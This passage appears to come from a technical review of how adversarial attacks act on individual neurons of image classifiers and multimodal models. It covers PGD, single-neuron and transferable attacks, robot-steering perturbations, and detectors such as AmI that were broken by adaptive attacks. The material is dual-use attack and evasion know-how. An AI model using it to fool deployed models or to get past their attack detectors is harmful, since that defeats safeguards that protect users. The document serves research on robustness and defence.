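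To find out whether sensitive neurons contribute to errors, the team ran targeted PGD on an ordinary VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10. In the layer before the logits, they multiplied each neuron's activation on the attacked image by its weight for the target class, which gives its exact contribution to the target logit. The rank correlation between the neurons' contribution and sensitivity was between 0.36 and 0.53 for the ten target classes, with an average of 0.428. For a ResNet-18 on 200 ImageNet classes, it was above 0.40 for more than half.

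Zhang and colleagues conclude that sensitive neurons contribute most to misclassification. The correlation of 0.428 supports this only weakly, since it accounts for about 18% of the variation in the ranks. Some correlation would arise anyway, because both measures use the activation on the attacked image and neurons with large outputs tend to have large changes. Also, a neuron that adds 5 to the target logit both before and after the attack has a high contribution but doesn't help explain the error. Measuring contribution as the weight times the change in activation would avoid this problem.

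They also compared the top 20 neurons in each ranking, using a similarity score based on the number of edits needed to turn one list into the other. The average score was 0.554. However, the printed formula can't produce a score below 0.5 for two lists of equal length, even if they share no neurons, and one class scored 0.46. The scores must come from some other calculation, which makes them hard to interpret.

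Attacks aimed at ten different target classes changed mostly the same neurons in the early layers, but different ones near the output. If InceptionV1 behaves similarly, an early neuron that changes when an attack makes the network classify diamondbacks as vine snakes would probably also change when the target class is armadillo. Such a neuron could still help cause the misclassification, but its label would explain little about why the network's output was vine snake.

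Sensitive neurons also matter for classifying benign images correctly. When Zhang and colleagues multiplied the outputs of the most sensitive 10% of neurons by about 0.7, the network could no longer classify these images. It still could when they weakened the same number of less sensitive neurons. Multiplying by 0.95 instead left benign accuracy about the same in both cases, but the network with weakened sensitive neurons resisted attacks better.

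### Neurons that respond in a different place

After an attack, a neuron can respond as strongly as before but to a different part of the picture. Zhang and colleagues' measure would detect this change, which a comparison of highest or average activations would miss. *Visual Analytics of Neuron Vulnerability to Adversarial Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes an example, found with a tool for exploring the 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18.

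Seven-step PGD attacks with a limit of eight grey levels succeeded on all 8,200 CIFAR-10 test images that the network had classified correctly. The tool ranks neurons by vulnerability in two ways. For an image-based ranking, it copies one small region at a time from the attacked image into the benign one and records how the class probabilities change. Neurons rank high if they respond to the regions that change these probabilities most. For a contribution-based ranking, it multiplies each neuron's activation by its weight for a class and measures the gap between the typical ranges for benign and attacked images.

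Neuron 403 ranked high only by the image-based method. When PGD made the classifier label a cat as a dog, the neuron's contribution hardly changed, but its response moved from the cat's face to the feet. The tool also groups neurons that respond to the same parts of an image. The responses of two other neurons in neuron 403's small group moved in the same way. In a wider group of 36, all the neurons responded to the attacked cat's feet and none to its face. On a benign photograph of a plane, a group of 95 neurons responded to nothing.

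Ranking neurons by contribution showed more clearly how the attack made the network classify planes as cars. Neuron 476 responds to the wheels of planes, and neuron 214 to the wheels of cars. The attack stopped neuron 476 from responding and made neuron 214 respond to the plane's wheels. When PGD made the network classify cars as planes, the two neurons swapped roles. Li and colleagues conclude that the network still detected wheels after the attack but mistook which vehicle they belonged to.

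This ranking may include neurons that the attack didn't change, because the tool seems to use the plane weights for the benign image and the car weights for the attacked one. For example, if a neuron's activation is 2 for both images and its weights are 0.5 for plane and −0.5 for car, its contribution would appear to drop from 1 to −1. For neurons 476 and 214, separate maps of where they respond show that their activations did change, but the maps don't show how much of the error those two neurons account for.

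### Why the snake study found so many unrelated neurons

In the studies by Bau and colleagues and by Kulkarni and Weng, attacks mainly change neurons that belong to the source class or the wrong class. Li and colleagues' wheel neurons fit this pattern. Yet Das and colleagues found that neurons for blue birds, spider legs and car hoods were among the most active when attacks caused diamondbacks to be classified as vine snakes.

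Adversarial training may explain the difference between the two studies' results, because Kulkarni and Weng studied only adversarially trained networks and Das and colleagues studied an ordinary one. Zhang and colleagues compared how much attacks changed the output of VGG-16's last convolutional layer with and without adversarial training. When attacks could change each pixel by at most one grey level, the average change was 1.08 times the size of the benign output in the ordinary network and 0.11 times in the adversarially trained one. With a limit of eight grey levels, the figures were 1.88 and 0.66.

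Two other papers compared ordinary and adversarially trained versions of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, using average activations in the layer before the logits. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Channel-wise Activation Suppressing* (Bai, Zeng and colleagues, 2021) counted how often each neuron was active on images of one class. In the ordinary network, PGD often activated neurons that benign images of that class rarely activated. Adversarial training reduced this effect but did not eliminate it. *CIFS* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) sorted neurons by their weight for the true class. PGD raised the activations of many neurons that count against that class, including roughly 150 of the 512 neurons in the adversarially trained network.

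These results show that ordinary networks change more under attack, but not that the extra neurons are unrelated to the error. A neuron that is rarely active on cars, or is evidence against them, may detect trucks. If PGD turns the car into a truck, Bai and colleagues would call that neuron redundant, while Kulkarni and Weng would put it on the list for the predicted class. Bai and colleagues also counted a neuron as active at just 1% of the highest activation in the layer, far below what Bluff requires.

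Bau and colleagues' result is better evidence on whether training explains the disagreement. Like Das and colleagues, they attacked an ordinary network and recorded each neuron's highest activation, but found the largest changes in neurons important to the source and target classes. So neither the lack of adversarial training nor the use of highest activations is enough to produce the snake result.

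Highest activations can still exaggerate a difference. In the last modules of InceptionV1, each neuron has an activation at each of 49 positions in a grid. If an attack raises a neuron's activation from 0 to 8 at one position, its highest activation rises by 8 and its average by only 0.16. Kulkarni and Weng preferred averages because the highest activation might come from a few specific images. Bau and colleagues took the highest activation within each image and then averaged over 1,000 images, so this objection doesn't apply to their measurements.

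Averaging over groups of neurons probably matters more. Suppose the lists for the other classes contain 400 neurons, each with an activation of 1, and an attack raises two of them to 6. The group's average rises by only 2.5%, about as much as in the TRADES-AWP network, but both neurons could easily enter Bluff's top five for a module. Kulkarni and Weng's average also keeps the sign of each change, so if half the neurons in a group rise from 1 to 3 and the other half fall from 3 to 1, the average stays the same.

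Averaging over many pairs of classes has a similar effect. Every attack has a source class and a wrong class, so the neurons for those classes fall into the same two groups each time. The unrelated neurons may differ between pairs, such as neurons for blue birds in one and spider legs in another, which would spread their changes thinly across a large group.

The definition of an unrelated neuron also differs between the studies. Bluff's exploited neurons are unrelated to only two of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and may normally help to identify another class. On CIFAR-10, Kulkarni and Weng's defence lists 50 neurons for each of the ten classes. If their analysis also used 50 per class, the lists could cover up to 500 of the 512 neurons in a ResNet-18, leaving as few as 12 that belong to no class. A blue-bird neuron would probably be on the list for birds.

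The choice of layers may also contribute, since Bluff takes neurons from nine modules and most of the other measurements come from the end of the network. Earlier neurons detect colours and textures that many classes share, so they are more likely to look unrelated to any particular pair of classes. But *Interpreting Adversarial Examples by Activation Promotion and Suppression* (2019), which applied network dissection to images attacked with PGD, suggests that changes in the early layers can be too subtle for that method to detect.

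The strength of the attack may matter too, since Das and colleagues counted fewer exploited neurons at the higher of two perturbation limits. But their l2 limits can't be compared directly with Kulkarni and Weng's l-infinity limit. In *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)* (2025), PGD with an l-infinity limit of 8/255 reduced a ResNet-18's accuracy to 0%, while the same limit in l2 left it at 96.3%.

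The disagreement is therefore probably smaller than it looks. A few unrelated neurons can respond strongly in a particular attack even if unrelated neurons hardly change on average. It is still uncertain whether that happened in the snake attack, because Bluff's lists can also change when the set of photographs changes.

### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Newer measurements support parts of both accounts. *DeepProv* (2025) compares graphs of a network's activity on benign and attacked inputs. It classified about half of the influential neurons as adversarial in a small CIFAR-10 network under PGD, and about 80% in a ResNet-18 under Square Attack. These results suggest that attacks involve many neurons beyond a handful of class detectors, although some of these neurons may belong to the wrong class.

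Stevinson and colleagues, whose paper first appeared as *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025), measured side effects on classes instead of neurons. In a vision transformer, an attack that changed an image's classification from truck to car also pushed it away from horse and towards ship. They predicted such side effects from the angles between the classes' weights in the final layer. When they limited that layer to two dimensions for CIFAR-10's ten classes, the correlation between predicted and measured effects was 0.89. With ten dimensions it was 0.16, and the attacks had little effect on classes other than the source and target. An attack's effect on other classes may therefore depend on how many dimensions the network has to separate them, which differs between the networks in the older studies.

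Training may also affect this spread. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) found that attacks on small models activated many interfering features at once after ordinary training, but only a few after adversarial training.

Averages of this kind can also help detect attacks. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) describes a detector for models that process both images and text. It uses a sparse autoencoder, an added network that rewrites a layer's activations as features, only a few of which are active at a time. The detector ranks the features by their average score on attacked images minus their average score on clean ones. It then monitors the top-ranked features, whether or not they cause the error.

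## Attacking, removing and masking chosen neurons

Deleting or weakening neurons can correct an error only if the error depends on them, whereas a detector can also monitor neurons that merely accompany the error. To test whether an error depends on a neuron, a researcher has to set the neuron's activation, let the rest of the network compute as usual and see what happens to the prediction. Comparing activations isn't enough, because an attack changes thousands of neurons together, while this intervention changes only the chosen neurons and whatever depends on them.

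### Restoring, injecting and removing activations

The most direct intervention on an attacked image is to restore a neuron to the activation it had on the benign image. If the source label returns, the error depended on the change in that neuron. A researcher can also do the reverse by injecting the attacked activation into the run on the benign image. If the label flips, that change alone is enough to cause the error. Both are forms of activation patching, which copies an activation from one run of a network into another. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) gives an example where copying the output of one part of a transformer between runs brings back the prediction "vacuum cleaner".

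Removal, also called ablation, usually sets the activation to zero, and its results are harder to interpret. If a neuron outputs 5 on a benign snake image and 6 on the attacked one, removal takes away all 6, although the attack added only 1. The prediction may change because of the lost 5, which the neuron outputs even without the attack. The deletion feature that Das and colleagues planned for Bluff would have this problem with any neuron that is already active on benign snake images.

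The label is a crude measure of success, since a neuron can contribute to an error without being decisive. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, recommends measuring a difference between logits. If m is the target logit minus the source logit, the share of the attack's effect that restoration removes is

R = (m_attacked − m_restored) / (m_attacked − m_benign)

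R is 0 if restoring the neuron does nothing and 1 if it undoes the attack completely. In the two-input example, restoring the hidden neuron gives an R of 0.93.

Restoration and injection can give conflicting results. Suppose an attack raises two neurons from 0 to 2, and the network makes the error whenever their sum is above 1. Injecting either neuron's attacked activation into the benign run causes the error, but restoring either one alone doesn't correct it, because the other is still at 2. If the threshold is 3 instead, restoring either neuron corrects the error, but injecting either one alone doesn't cause it. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves that injection and removal can conflict in a similar way, with any number of components above one. A researcher who tried only one kind of intervention on one neuron at a time could easily dismiss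 a neuron that matters.

An intervention can also restore the correct label even if the chosen neurons did not cause the error, because an attacked image just beyond the decision boundary may regain its label after almost any disturbance. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, a 2026 paper on ablation in vision models, therefore compares each intervention with arbitrary changes of the same size at the same point in the network. For the blue neurons in the snake attack, the equivalent control would be changing other neurons in the same module by the same amount.

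### Attacks aimed at a single neuron

In *One Neuron to Fool Them All*, Suri and Evans (2020) defined a neuron's sensitivity as how much its output alone would have to change to flip the label. Zhang and colleagues instead used the term for how much a neuron changes under attack.

For a neuron in the last hidden layer, the answer is exact. Adding δ to neuron i raises the logit of each class c by W_ic · δ, where W_ic is the neuron's weight for that class. The source class y and a wrong class ŷ therefore tie when

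Δ(i, x) = (l_y − l_ŷ) / (W_iŷ − W_iy)

Here l_y and l_ŷ are the two logits. The sensitivity is the smallest such change over all wrong classes, and a small value means the neuron is sensitive. If the logits are 5 for diamondback and 3 for vine snake, a neuron with weights of −0.2 and 0.3 for these classes would have to rise by 2/0.5 = 4. Another neuron, with weights of 0.10 and 0.05, would have to fall by 40. If its activation is 3, it can't fall that far, because a ReLU can't output a negative number. The formula depends only on the logits and weights, so it doesn't account for whether any image could produce the required change.

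Suri and Evans used the formula to aim an attack. For each image, they picked the most sensitive neuron and calculated what the network would output if that neuron alone changed by Δ. They then searched within the usual limit for an image whose output came as close as possible to this. They also tried the 4, 8 or 16 most sensitive neurons. The table gives success rates under l-infinity limits of 8/255 for a VGG-19 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet:

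| Network | Full PGD | 1 neuron | 4 neurons | 8 neurons | 16 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 99.9% | 34.1% | 74.9% | 96.6% | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarially trained | 50.7% | 15.7% | 33.2% | 41.2% | 47.9% |
| CIFAR-10, trained for low sensitivity | 49.5% | 27.4% | 56.9% | 64.6% | 66.9% |
| ImageNet, ordinary | 99.9% | 98.1% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| ImageNet, adversarially trained | 62.3% | 31.9% | 44.4% | 47.4% | 48.6% |

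An attacker can change only the image, and changing it to move one neuron moves others too. The figure of 98.1% for one neuron on ImageNet therefore doesn't mean that a single neuron caused 98.1% of the errors. The attack compares only the network's outputs and doesn't hold the other neurons fixed. On CIFAR-10, many different changes to the 512 neurons in the last hidden layer would produce the same ten logits.

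Suri and Evans found evidence that the chosen neuron isn't always the one that causes the misclassification. In their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, roughly the last 100 neurons in the sensitivity ranking hardly varied between images, so any image was unlikely to move them by the required amount. Attacks aimed at these neurons still caused misclassifications. Other neurons must have changed the labels, while the chosen one mainly determined which logits the attack targeted.

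Suri and Evans obtained the figures for 4, 8 and 16 neurons by running a separate attack for each neuron and counting a success if any of them worked. If each attack on the ordinary CIFAR-10 network had an independent 34.1% chance of success, at least one of 16 attacks would succeed 99.9% of the time, which is the reported rate. Attacks on the same image aren't independent, but the calculation shows how much repetition alone could raise the success rate.

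Suri and Evans trained the network in the table's third row with an added loss term that limits how much any one neuron can influence the result. They concluded that this network resisted l-infinity attacks slightly better than the adversarially trained network, because full PGD succeeded on 49.5% of images compared with 50.7%. But the 16 single-neuron attacks succeeded on 66.9%, compared with 47.9% for the adversarially trained network. PGD should be the stronger attack, so it was probably getting poor gradients from this network, and the network was less robust than its PGD result suggests.

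Injection would be a cleaner test of one neuron, and in the last hidden layer its effect can be calculated with arithmetic alone. If the attack raises the first neuron in the example by 1, the gap between the logits shrinks from 2 to 1.5, and other neurons must close the rest. Suri and Evans don't report how much their chosen neurons' activations changed.

More recently, researchers have targeted neurons in the middle of a network to produce images that also fool other networks. In *NAT*, Nakka and Alahi (2025) first examined an older method that trains a generator, a network that outputs a perturbation for any photograph, to change a whole layer of VGG-16 as much as possible. The method changed one of the layer's 512 neurons dramatically and a few others moderately, but left about 83% largely unaffected. Feature visualisations of the eight neurons that changed most showed similar circular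 textures, and the perturbations were also circular patterns, whatever the photograph showed.

Nakka and Alahi instead trained a separate generator for each neuron, with the sole objective of changing that neuron's map. After a short trial of all 512, they fully trained the 40 whose images transferred best. With a limit of ten grey levels, a single attempt changed the label of 84.0% of images on average across 16 other convolutional networks, compared with 71.5% for the best earlier method. Across seven transformers, it changed 25.0%, compared with 18.9%. Trying ten generators in turn raised the success rate to 93.9% on the convolutional networks and 44.9% on the transformers.

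The other networks don't contain the VGG-16 neuron, so it can't have caused their errors. Nakka and Alahi think the attack transfers because different convolutional networks learn similar features, which would also explain why it works less well on transformers. Their analysis of the older method is more relevant to the snake study, because it found that even an attack designed to change a whole layer mostly affected a few neurons with similar textures. A neuron may therefore change most under attack because it is easy to change, whatever its effect on the label.

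### Neurons that change most and neurons that matter most

In *SteerTrace*, Dai, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested directly whether the neurons that change most under attack are the ones that cause the attack's effect. They studied eight world action models, networks that control robots and predict the video the robot's cameras will record. For each model, they made one perturbation with an l-infinity limit of 4/255 and added it to every camera frame. It steered the robot's movements towards a target the attacker chose, and almost every task failed.

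They then restored chosen neurons to their benign activations and measured what share of the steering disappeared. These models are transformers, so a neuron here is a unit in one of their feed-forward layers and not a convolutional channel. One ranking used the size of each neuron's change under attack. The other, called attribution, multiplied the change by the gradient:

attribution = Σ (a_attacked − a_benign) × ∂T/∂a

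The sum is over all positions and processing steps, a is the neuron's activation, and T measures how far the attack moves the robot's action towards the target. The importance score in AEVis also uses the gradient, but multiplies it by the whole activation instead of its change.

Restoring the 1,024 neurons with the highest attribution, 0.36% of those in the relevant layers, removed 72% to 96% of the steering in six models. Restoring the same number of random neurons removed at most 4%. In every model, restoring the 1,024 neurons that changed most removed far less than restoring the high-attribution neurons. Dai and colleagues chose the neurons using one set of frames and tested them on another. The selection worked equally well on tasks they had not used to make it.

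The same mismatch appeared in patterns of change across many neurons. In each model, the largest pattern accounted for 41% to 66% of the total change, measured by squared size, but alone it reproduced at most 7% of the steering. The next 15 patterns accounted for 11% to 18% of the change, but removing them cancelled 96% to 99% of the steering in seven of the models, compared with 13% to 39% for 15 random patterns.

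A robot controller under one fixed perturbation is easier to study than an image classifier under PGD. The same perturbation is applied to every frame, so it may act through the same neurons each time, whereas PGD computes a new perturbation for every photograph. The result is still strong evidence against using the size of a neuron's change to measure its effect.

*Interpreting Speckle Effects Through Neuron Interventions* (Singh and Krishna, 2026) found a similar result for speckle, the grainy noise in radar images, using a transformer that reconstructs hidden parts of a scene. It identified 36 neurons that respond more strongly to speckle than to similar textures. Restoring these neurons to their noise-free values made the reconstruction slightly worse, with a recovery of −2.5%, which suggests that speckle does not damage the reconstruction through them. Restoring 64 other neurons, chosen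 by attribution, recovered 44.1% of the accuracy lost to speckle.

Singh and Krishna also distinguished neurons that are selective for noise from neurons that change a lot when noise is present, two groups that comparisons of activations tend to mix. In a further test on new scenes, the 64 neurons that changed most in the same layer recovered 29.1%, compared with 44.7% for those chosen by attribution and 0.2% to 5.1% for random sets. Size of change was a useful guide here, though less useful than attribution, while selectivity was no use. Bluff's exploited neurons resemble the selective ones, since Das and colleagues chose neurons that rank high on attacked images but not on benign ones.

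As another control, Singh and Krishna gave the 64 neurons noise-free activations from a different scene. They scaled the activations from the correct and wrong scenes so that both changed the layer's output by the same amount. Activations from the correct scene recovered 44.4%, and those from the wrong scene gave −20.2%. The improvement therefore came from information about the scene, not from disturbing the layer. Work on PGD could use the same control by restoring a diamondback's neurons with activations from a photograph of another object.

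### Deleting the most sensitive neurons

Suri and Evans originally hoped to make networks more robust by pruning (permanently removing) sensitive neurons, but no amount of pruning improved robustness while preserving accuracy. Removing the 20% of neurons that were most sensitive on average lowered accuracy by 9 percentage points and robustness by 3. They saw the same trend in ordinary and adversarially trained networks. Removing nearly half the neurons, starting with the least sensitive, made almost no difference.

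The formula for sensitivity helps explain this. If a neuron's weights for the two classes are far apart, it needs only a small change to flip the label, but it is also good at distinguishing the classes. Pruning by sensitivity therefore removes many of the most informative neurons.

The drop in robust accuracy may partly reflect the drop in ordinary accuracy, because an image that the network misclassifies without an attack can't count as robust. For example, a network with an accuracy of 80% and a robust accuracy of 45% would have 71% and 42% after the reported drops. The share of correctly classified images that withstand the attack would rise from 56% to 59%. A user would still be worse off, but the pruned neurons might have contributed to some attacks.

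These results don't rule out deleting Bluff's exploited neurons, because Das and colleagues selected those neurons differently. Since exploited neurons rank lower on benign images of diamondbacks and vine snakes, removing them might do little harm to accuracy on those two classes, but it could do more harm to others. A network without its blue-bird neurons may be worse at recognising blue birds, and deleting the exploited neurons for every pair of classes could remove much of the network.

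The closest test of the proposal is older than Bluff. Gao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *DeepCloak*, compared benign images with versions attacked by the fast gradient sign method. They added up how much each neuron in the last hidden layer changed and set the neurons with the largest totals to zero. All the figures below except the last row are for CIFAR-10:

| Network | Neurons in the layer | Accuracy under attack, none removed | 1% removed | 10% removed |
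|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, 164 layers | 256 | 29.6% | 39.2% | not given |
| VGG | 512 | 23.6% | 24.4% | 26.3% |
| Wide ResNet | 640 | 25.5% | 26.5% | 29.7% |
| Small network, handwritten digits | 200 | 55.9% | 56.0% | 58.4% |

On the ResNet, removing 1%, or two or three neurons, raised accuracy under attack by almost 10 points and lowered accuracy on benign images by only 0.6 points. Removing 2% raised accuracy under attack to 42.3%, and removing more did not raise it further. The other networks improved much less, so the result may be specific to the ResNet.

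Gao and colleagues used only a one-step attack, and networks that withstand one-step attacks can fail completely against PGD. Their description also suggests that they tested every version of a network on the same attacked images. If so, the result would mean that a few neurons in the ResNet were needed for some of the errors, but not that the network would resist a new attack made after those neurons were removed.

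Zhang and colleagues weakened the neurons that change most under PGD. A multiplier of 0.95 slightly improved robustness, but smaller multipliers reversed the gain. The researchers attribute this to a trade-off between robustness and accuracy.

*On the Effect of Pruning on Adversarial Robustness* (2021) reports a more favourable result from ordinary pruning, which doesn't select neurons by their response to attacks. Removing filters or whole layers from a ResNet-56 improved its accuracy under the fast gradient sign method without hurting its accuracy on benign images. The gain was larger when the attacker used the unpruned network to craft the attack. This is again a one-step attack. If almost any pruning helps against it, a gain from removing exploited neurons would not show that those neurons mattered more than others.

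If the neurons that one attack exploits are deleted, an attacker may also be able to adapt by using others. In *SteerTrace*, Dai and colleagues made a second version of the attack that left the model's predicted video close to normal. In two models, this version relied on largely different neurons. Restoring one attack's neurons removed only 16% to 35% of the other's effect, while restoring an attack's own neurons removed 91% to 107%. In three other models, the two sets of neurons were largely interchangeable.

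### Strengthening the neurons for eyes and noses

Tao, Ma and colleagues (2018), in *Attacks Meet Interpretability*, tried to detect attacks by strengthening neurons that people can interpret and weakening the rest. They reasoned that a face recognition network should identify a person by features such as the eyes and nose, and that an attack must work through other, less interpretable neurons. If so, this adjustment should change the network's answer on an attacked image but not on a benign one.

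Tao and colleagues looked for the neurons for noses by replacing the nose in a photograph with other people's noses and selecting the neurons that changed by more than the layer's median. They then pasted the original nose onto other faces and looked for neurons that changed little or not at all. A neuron had to pass both tests, because the first also picks out neurons that respond to the face as a whole, and the second removes many of these. They repeated this for ten photographs and took a majority vote.

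The result is a second version of the network, with the selected neurons strengthened and the others weakened. The detector flags an image when the two versions identify it as different people. Tao and colleagues reported that it caught 94% of attacked images on average across seven kinds of attack, with false alarms on 9.91% of benign images. An earlier detector caught 55%, with 23.3% false alarms.

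Carlini (2019), in *Is AmI (Attacks Meet Interpretability) Robust to Adversarial Examples?*, concluded that the AmI detector is not robust. Under an l-infinity limit of 0.01, untargeted attacks that didn't take the detector into account reduced its detection rate to 0%, below its false alarm rate. Carlini counted an attack as successful if any of several attempts on a photograph evaded detection, and the median number of attempts was 25. This is a reasonable standard for security, since an attacker can often try again, but the 0% rate doesn't mean that the detector missed every attacked image.

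Ma, Ye and Mehnaz (2023), in *Attacks Meet Interpretability (AmI) Evaluation and Findings*, reproduced Carlini's 0% detection rate, then changed one setting, β, which controls how much the detector strengthens the selected neurons. For a neuron five standard deviations above the minimum, the multiplier is 1.23 at the default β of 60 and 1.78 at a β of 5. With β at 5, the detector caught all the images it had missed before.

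Ma and colleagues also found that, at the default setting, the detector caught 19% and 40% of images in two versions of an attack that pastes a patch onto the photograph. Tao and colleagues had reported 97% and 98%. To match the published rates for all the attacks they checked, Ma and colleagues needed values of β from 8 to 19, depending on the attack. A defender who doesn't know which attack is coming can't choose β this way.

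The 2025 successor, *Enhancing Adversarial Example Detection Through Model Explanation*, by Ma and Ye, reports detection and false alarm counts for both settings. At the lower setting, a β of 5, the detector caught all 1,320 images that fooled the original network, but it also raised an alarm on 4,948 of the 5,385 images that the network still classified correctly, a false alarm rate of 92%. Alarms this frequent would catch nearly all the images that fooled the network even if the detector couldn't tell them from the rest. At the default setting, it raised only 10 false alarms on 4,251 correctly classified images and caught 10 of the 13 that fooled the network. The two runs covered different numbers of images, so the rates aren't strictly comparable.

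Ma and Ye therefore have a good case that Carlini's test reflects one setting and that earlier evaluations paid too little attention to false alarms. They also found that the detector's output varied with the operating system and software framework. But their results don't show that the detector is robust, because they tested the new setting on attacks made before the change, and an attacker who knew the new setting could adapt to it.

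Tao and colleagues' detector also rests on the doubtful assumption that attacks avoid interpretable neurons. When Bau and colleagues attacked a photograph of a ski resort, interpretable neurons for beds and sofas became more active. If an attack on a face works by activating neurons for another person's nose, strengthening the nose neurons could make the error worse.

### Masking all but one class's neurons

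Kulkarni and Weng built a defence on their finding that successful attacks shift activation from the true class's neurons to those of the wrong class. It runs each image through the network twice. The first pass, on a slightly noisy copy of the image, gives a provisional label. In the second pass, a mask in the last hidden layer keeps the neurons most important to that label and suppresses the others:

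ŷ = softmax(f(x + v)/τ)

prediction = h((M ŷ) · A(x))

Here f is the network's logits, v the noise, A(x) the activations in the masked layer and h the rest of the network. Each column of M lists the neurons to keep for one class. τ is small (0.01), so ŷ puts nearly all its weight on one class. On CIFAR-10, the mask keeps 50 neurons out of 512 or 640, depending on the network.

The defence needs no training and takes about twice as long as an ordinary prediction. Kulkarni and Weng tested it with AutoAttack on networks that had already undergone adversarial training, and report average gains in robust accuracy of 2.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 4.9 on CIFAR-100 (a similar set with 100 classes) and 2.8 on ImageNet. There is no evidence that the mask would protect an ordinary network like InceptionV1.

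An adaptive attack is a harder test, because the attacker designs it with knowledge of the defence. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) recounts how adaptive attackers evaded ten detection methods in early work and later broke all thirteen defences in a group published between 2018 and 2020. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) reports that adaptive attacks largely bypass existing defences against adversarial patches, although one of the tested defences remained robust.

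Kulkarni and Weng's defence keeps the wrong neurons when the provisional label is wrong. They tested it with nine attacks, six of which targeted this weakness, and counted an image as broken if any attack succeeded. The average gain in robust accuracy fell to about 1.5 points, and their better ranking gained roughly 0.9 points on ImageNet. In the same test, three earlier defences that also work at prediction time changed robust accuracy by between −0.4 and +0.5 points.

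Experiments with parts of the defence switched off show where the gain comes from. These figures are for the TRADES-AWP network on CIFAR-10:

| Noise in the first pass | Neurons kept in the second pass | Robust accuracy, AutoAttack | Robust accuracy, nine attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | All | 56.15% | 56.12% |
| Yes | 50 random neurons per class | 56.20% | 56.15% |
| No | 50 most important per class | 58.59% | 56.12% |
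| Yes | 50 most important per class | 59.61% | 57.88% |

Random masks gave no improvement, so the choice of neurons matters. Without noise, the gain under AutoAttack disappeared in the stronger test. The gain had evidently come from AutoAttack's difficulty in attacking the two passes together, so a defence that withstands a standard attack still needs an adaptive test.

Attacks had reduced this network's accuracy from 85.36% to 56.12%, a loss of about 29 points, and the mask recovered only 1.76 of them, or 6%. The masked neurons may have caused more than 6% of the errors, because the provisional label is often wrong under attack, and the mask then protects the wrong class.

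Choosing the mask by the true label would avoid this problem, but it would make a poor test of causes. A mask that keeps only the cat neurons favours the answer "cat" on any image, attacked or not. A control would apply masks for wrong classes to benign images and measure how often the classifier picks those classes. If a dog mask made it label most benign cat images as dogs, a cat mask that corrected an attacked cat image would prove little. Restoring the same neurons to their benign activations would avoid this bias, because it favours a class only if the benign activations already did.

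### Predicting failures with recognisable features

An explanation of an error is more credible if it correctly predicts errthat nobody has seen yet. Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021) used attacks to make such predictions in *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*. Unlike PGD attacks, theirs are plainly visible. An image generator produces a patch covering one sixteenth of the photograph, and the attack adjusts numbers inside the generator instead of individual pixels. The patches tend to contain shapes and textures that a person can describe.

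Casper and colleagues made patches that caused a ResNet-50 to label bees as flies. The patches contained coloured circles, which suggested that the network associates bees near colourful balls with the class "fly". They tested this by pasting a photograph of a traffic light into a picture of a bee. The network's label changed from "bee" with 55% confidence to "fly" with 97% confidence.

A traffic light has the coloured circles but not the fine pixel patterns that an optimised patch might contain, so its success is good evidence that the network responds to the visible feature. Casper and colleagues also checked that patches don't work just by showing the target class. When they pasted in ordinary pictures of that class, the network's average confidence in it was only 0.24%.

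However, they tried up to ten natural objects for most of these attacks, and their examples are the six photographs out of 50 on which the pasted object had the strongest effect. They describe the tests as a proof of concept. The results show that such failures exist, but give little evidence of how common they are.

Earlier researchers had built similar tests from interpretations of neurons, using feature visualisation and network dissection. For comparison, Casper and colleagues tried a method based on feature visualisation. They found no evidence that it helped identify useful objects to paste to make the network confuse Indian elephants with African elephants. The two classes share many features, so knowing what activates a neuron may not reveal what distinguishes one class from the other. The same problem could arise with diamondbacks and vine snakes.

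### A test of the blue neurons

Das and colleagues' account of the snake attack implies a prediction of this kind. If blue neurons push the network towards vine snake, adding something blue to a photograph of a diamondback should raise the vine snake logit relative to the diamondback logit. A researcher could test this by pasting in patches of sky or blue birds that activate the blue neurons about as strongly as the PGD attack does.

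Any pasted patch hides part of the picture, so each blue patch would need a red or grey control patch of the same size in the same position. The researcher should choose the photographs and patches in advance and report the results for all of them. Measuring the logits of unrelated classes such as armadillo would also help, because blue might help every other class just by weakening the diamondback prediction.

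A negative result would be evidence against the general claim that blue suggests vine snake, but it wouldn't show what happened in the PGD attack. For example, sky activates the blue neurons at the edge of the picture, while PGD may activate them on the snake's body, where their signal could combine with that of the snake neurons. A positive result wouldn't show that the neurons Bluff identified are responsible, since blue patches might act through other neurons.

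The researcher would therefore also need to restore the blue neurons in the attacked images. Suppose the attack raises the margin between the vine snake and diamondback logits from −6 to 3, and restoring the blue neurons lowers it to −1. R would be 4/9, or 44%. If restoring control neurons that had changed equally in the same modules removed only about 5% of the increase, this would be good evidence that the blue neurons contribute to the error, even though the image is probably still close to the boundary. If restoring the controls also removed about 44%, the blue neurons would contribute no more than the controls.

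The same experiment could test the route Das and colleagues suggested, in which the blue neurons act through the neurons for green leaves. If they are right, restoring the blue neurons should also reduce the activation of the leaf neurons. If the leaf neurons stay as active as before while the margin falls, the blue neurons affect the label in some other way.

Finally, the researcher could run PGD again while holding the blue neurons at their benign activations. The attack would probably still succeed with a large enough perturbation. If it needed a clearly larger perturbation than before, and fixing the control neurons had no such effect, the blue neurons would have made the network easier to fool. If it succeeded with a perturbation of the same size, the attack could work through other neurons, and deleting the blue ones would provide little defence.

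## What adversarial training changes inside a network

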